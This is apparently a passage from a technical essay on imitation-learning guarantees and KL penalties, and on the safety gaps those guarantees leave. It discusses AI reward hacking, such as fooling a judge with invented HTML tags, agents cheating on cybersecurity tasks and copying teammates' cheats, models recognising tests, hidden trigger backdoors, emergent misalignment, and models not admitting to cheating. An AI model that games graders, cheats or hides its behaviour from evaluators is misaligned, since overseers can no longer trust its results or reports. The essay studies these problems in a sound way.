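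Others keep a weak penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) keeps the penalty for stability, though it has little effect on scores. *Euston* (2026) uses a β of 0.001 and notes that this gives the policy a lot of freedom. Ignoring GRPO's normalization, this β caps the increase in a reply's probability at a factor of $e^{1000}$, which is too large to offer any protection.

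Not every KL penalty keeps the model close to an imitator. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed under sparse reward without a KL term. That term penalized distance from the policy that had just generated the training data, so although it stabilizes training, it doesn't limit how far the model can drift over many updates.

### Reward exploitation with and without it

Whether the penalty helps depends on how easy the reward is to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on Qwen2.5 models. The table shows the results for models with 1.5 billion parameters. The first row gives the share of replies that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference reply, and the other rows give true accuracy on school mathematics problems.

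| Source of reward | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Rule that checks the answer | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Small language model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. With the KL penalty, models of this size clearly improved instead of collapsing. The penalty didn't help with the rule-based reward, and it lowered the accuracy of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 52.1% to 44.2%. These results fit with many developers choosing to drop the penalty for mathematics, and suggest that dropping it is riskier when a model does the grading. Gradient regularization, which steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward, did better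 than the KL penalty in all three cases without keeping the model close to its starting point.

The penalty may only delay the damage. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a model for its own confidence, which is easy to raise without solving anything. With a penalty weight (β) of 0.005, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and fell to 13.0% by step 80. Without the penalty, accuracy was 9.3% at step 200, though the different numbers of steps make the comparison rough.

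Even if training optimizes the penalized reward perfectly, it doesn't favor correct answers over wrong ones that the grader accepts. Both earn the same reward, so both become more likely by the same factor. Suppose a base model answers correctly 30% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts 3% of the time. Once training makes nearly every answer pass, about 91% are correct and 9% are accepted errors. Accepted errors are then about three times as common as before, although there are still ten correct answers for each one.

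Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this constant ratio as a baseline and show that the ratio changes in real training because all prompts share the same weights. They trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty checker. At the start, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each accepted wrong answer passed on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, the share averaged 16.0%, with large differences between runs, and it rose much further at a higher learning rate. A faulty checker is therefore more dangerous when it accepts the same wrong answer on every problem than when it accepts an unrelated one on each.

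Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no correction based only on the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the correct answers and the accepted errors were swapped, the training record would be the same, so an update that helps in one case does harm in the other. The result covers KL penalties. Their method adds audits, in which someone determines whether some of the accepted replies are correct. In a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell, training with these audits reversed the trend.

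## Which safety questions do the bounds not address?

Imitation bounds compare a model with its expert on prompts from the training distribution. They don't cover whether the expert behaves well, how the model responds to other kinds of prompts, or what it learns from the data besides the task.

### A faithful copy of a bad expert

A perfect copy of the expert has zero regret even if the expert does harm. If 1% of the training conversations contain deception or abuse, 1% of the model's conversations will too, and more data of the same kind only makes the copy more exact.

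To lower the rate, the developer has to change who the expert is, for example by filtering the data. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful, m the share of these that the filter misses, and f the share of harmless conversations that it removes by mistake. After filtering, the harmful share is

$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With p = 1%, m = 5% and f = 2%, this is about one in 1,900. The expert is now the original group of writers, restricted to conversations that pass the filter. Labels can have a similar effect without deleting conversations. If the developer marks each conversation as clean or harmful and includes the marks in training, then when the model is asked for a clean conversation, the expert is the same group of writers, restricted to conversations marked clean.

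However, filtering can also remove demonstrations the learner needs. If a developer deletes every conversation with an abusive user, the new expert behaves better, but the learner has no examples of how to answer abusive users.

Selection can also make the expert worse. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run for cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 15.4% of all runs passed by cheating. A developer who kept only the passing runs for fine-tuning, as many do, would get an expert that cheats in 37.1% of its demonstrations.

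### Prompts that never appear in training

The distances in the bounds are averages over prompts. If ρ(x) is the probability of prompt x in training, and $D_x^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's and the learner's replies to x, then

$$D^2=\sum_x\rho(x)\,D_x^2$$

A prompt with ρ(x) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, however much the replies differ.

Two policies can answer every training prompt exactly as the expert does but differ on one other prompt, which asks for help with a weapon. One policy refuses and the other complies. Both have a D² of zero and give any possible training set the same likelihood, so no imitation bound distinguishes them.

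A better training method can't solve this problem if it relies only on the demonstrations, because they would be the same whichever policy the expert followed. The learner has to guess, as in the earlier example with a rare state.

Rare prompts cause a milder version of the problem. If a kind of prompt makes up a share g of the training data, the average squared distance on those prompts is at most D²/g. With D² = 0.001, this is 0.1 for prompts that make up 1% of the data. For prompts rarer than one in 2,000, the bound exceeds 2, the largest possible squared distance, so it guarantees nothing.

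None of this implies that models fail on new prompts. They often handle them well, but the bounds can't take credit for it.

When agents work in teams, their prompts include other agents' writing, which a test of a single agent may not cover. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

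The effect carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Since one agent's output becomes part of another agent's prompt, a few cheats can change the distribution of prompts for the whole team.

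Instructions also affected how often models cheated in Kouremetis's study. A prompt that listed the forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but anti-cheating prompts increased cheating in four of the models. Safety training can also leave much of a model's behavior unchanged. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it had mainly affected the first few output tokens.

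### Hidden triggers and recognizable tests

The example of two policies that differ on a single prompt also applies to a model with a hidden trigger. Such a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains a particular string. An attacker might plant that string in the training data along with the harmful response. A perfect imitator would then learn the trigger, because it treats the attacker's data as expert demonstrations.

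Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, so a billion random test prompts would almost certainly miss the right one. A trigger could also be a common phrase or a date, which testers might find more easily if they thought to try it.

A model that recognizes tests doesn't need a secret string, since any difference between test prompts and real ones can serve as the trigger. But the difference also limits how much bad behavior the tests can miss. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. For any act A in the model's reply,

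$$P_{\text{use}}(A)\le P_{\text{test}}(A)+\delta$$

This holds because the model has a fixed probability of committing the act on each prompt, and switching from one distribution of prompts to the other can change the average probability by at most δ.

Given equal numbers of test prompts and real prompts, the best possible classifier can tell them apart with accuracy (1 + δ)/2. If that accuracy is 60%, δ is 0.2, and a model that behaves perfectly in every test could misbehave on at most 20% of real prompts, however good it is at recognizing tests. More realistic tests, such as those built from real conversations, lower this limit. But like the earlier additive bound, the limit is of little use for very rare acts.

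Tests before release have missed serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that its audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as what it later found. The company has since added tests that target these behaviors, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The audits may have included too few relevant situations, so their failure doesn't by itself show that a model recognized it was being audited.

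### What else the model learns

Many policies fit the same demonstrations about equally well, and which one a developer gets depends on how the model generalizes. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found the same effect in other settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

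A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless would also fit this kind of data. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, showed that a model can learn such a narrow solution if training adds a KL penalty, but the generally misaligned solution had a lower loss and was more robust to disturbances. A developer who picked the model with the lowest loss on the fine-tuning data would therefore tend to get the more dangerous one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating only 1% to 5% of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty in other domains.

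In these cases, a careful reader could see that something was wrong with the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described a case where this is much harder. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these numbers sometimes came to prefer cats too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Kitkana and Arora note in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) that a student can acquire misaligned behavior the same way.

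Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this happens. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L_T$, such as a loss that rewards liking cats, which changes its weights by $\Delta_T$. The student then takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, and α the student's step size. With squared error as the imitation loss, and ignoring terms that vanish for small steps,

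$$\Delta_S=\alpha J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\alpha\left\|J\Delta_T\right\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step $\Delta_S$ therefore never points away from the teacher's. Since the teacher moved in the direction that lowers $L_T$, the student's step can't raise $L_T$, and it lowers $L_T$ if the teacher's outputs on the student's inputs changed.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows how this works. Its score for a certain number is u + v, its score for cats is u, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to score cats higher raises u to 0.1, so the teacher's number score also rises to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match that number score. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so they end up at 0.05 each. The student's number score now equals the teacher's, and its cat score has risen to 0.05 without any data about cats.

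The shared start is essential because without it, the same derivatives J would not apply to both models. A student with a different random start may use its weights differently. If u lowered that student's cat score, the same training would weaken its preference for cats. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives the one-step result in more detail and finds that the effect weakens when the student is trained on only a few of the teacher's outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the student's first update, not the result of a long training run.

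Kitkana and Arora studied longer training in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. One copy of the network, the teacher, learned to recognize digits. A second copy, the student, started from the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

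They then removed from each of the student's updates the part that also improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs about as well as before. The two versions of the student therefore had nearly the same imitation error on the training inputs but very different accuracy at recognizing digits. The removed part was tiny, since the gradients for imitation and digit recognition had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075, where 1 would mean that they point the same way. A penalty that kept the student close to its starting point early in training lowered accuracy only to 49%.

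For language models, the effect depends heavily on the training method. LoRA fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), fine-tuning all the weights did not pass on the trait in any of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The optimizer also mattered. The trait appeared reliably with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, which reached a comparably low loss.

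These results make it seem less likely that subliminal learning is a general feature of distillation. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers can't tell whether the results for its models also depend on LoRA. The finding about optimizers confirms that students with a low loss on the numbers can still differ in what else they have learned.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The harm depends on how a particular model generalizes from the examples, which can't be determined by screening their content. Developers therefore also need to test the trained model on prompts unlike its training data.

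### Skill and cheating are separate measurements

An undetected cheat earns the same reward as an honest solution, so two models that each have a pass rate of 80% have zero regret relative to each other, even if one never cheats and the other cheats in 30% of its runs. How often a model cheats therefore has to be measured separately from its regret.

Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, nearly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Fable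 5.2.

That is a fivefold difference between two models of similar ability, but it is uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model would score 4% whether it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The differences across all the models are much larger, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

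Results also vary between tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran each of several models 475 times on hacking tasks with explicit limits. GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These models are older than the two leaders on Gray Swan's tracker, so the results don't contradict each other, but a low rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. The institute concluded that training techniques, "and not just raw capability," substantially shape cheating, according to The Decoder.

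Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for an audit. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and that they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time.

### Where the bounds do limit harm

These findings don't contradict the theorems, and the theorems' assumptions are reasonable in some applications. Suppose a company trains a model on experienced staff's email replies to customers' questions. The staff give wrong information about refunds in 1% of their replies, which is annoying but not disastrous. New emails resemble the old ones, and the model sees everything the staff saw. If D² is 0.001, the bound for a single act implies that the model's error rate is at most 1.7%.

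Here the expert is trustworthy, the prompts stay the same, and the harm is frequent enough to measure. An audit of 10,000 replies should find no more than about 170 such errors, allowing for random variation, so the company can check the guarantee directly. The limit also holds however the model generalizes. A hidden trigger or an odd preference for cats can affect its replies to customers only within the limit set by D².

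Safety training can also help on prompts it doesn't cover, even without a guarantee. In a study on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods against ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best method also made the model safer in a separate audit with multi-turn conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Such results would give the company with the refund emails some reason for optimism if it later opened the model to the public, but the 1.7% limit would no longer apply because the public's prompts would come from a different distribution.
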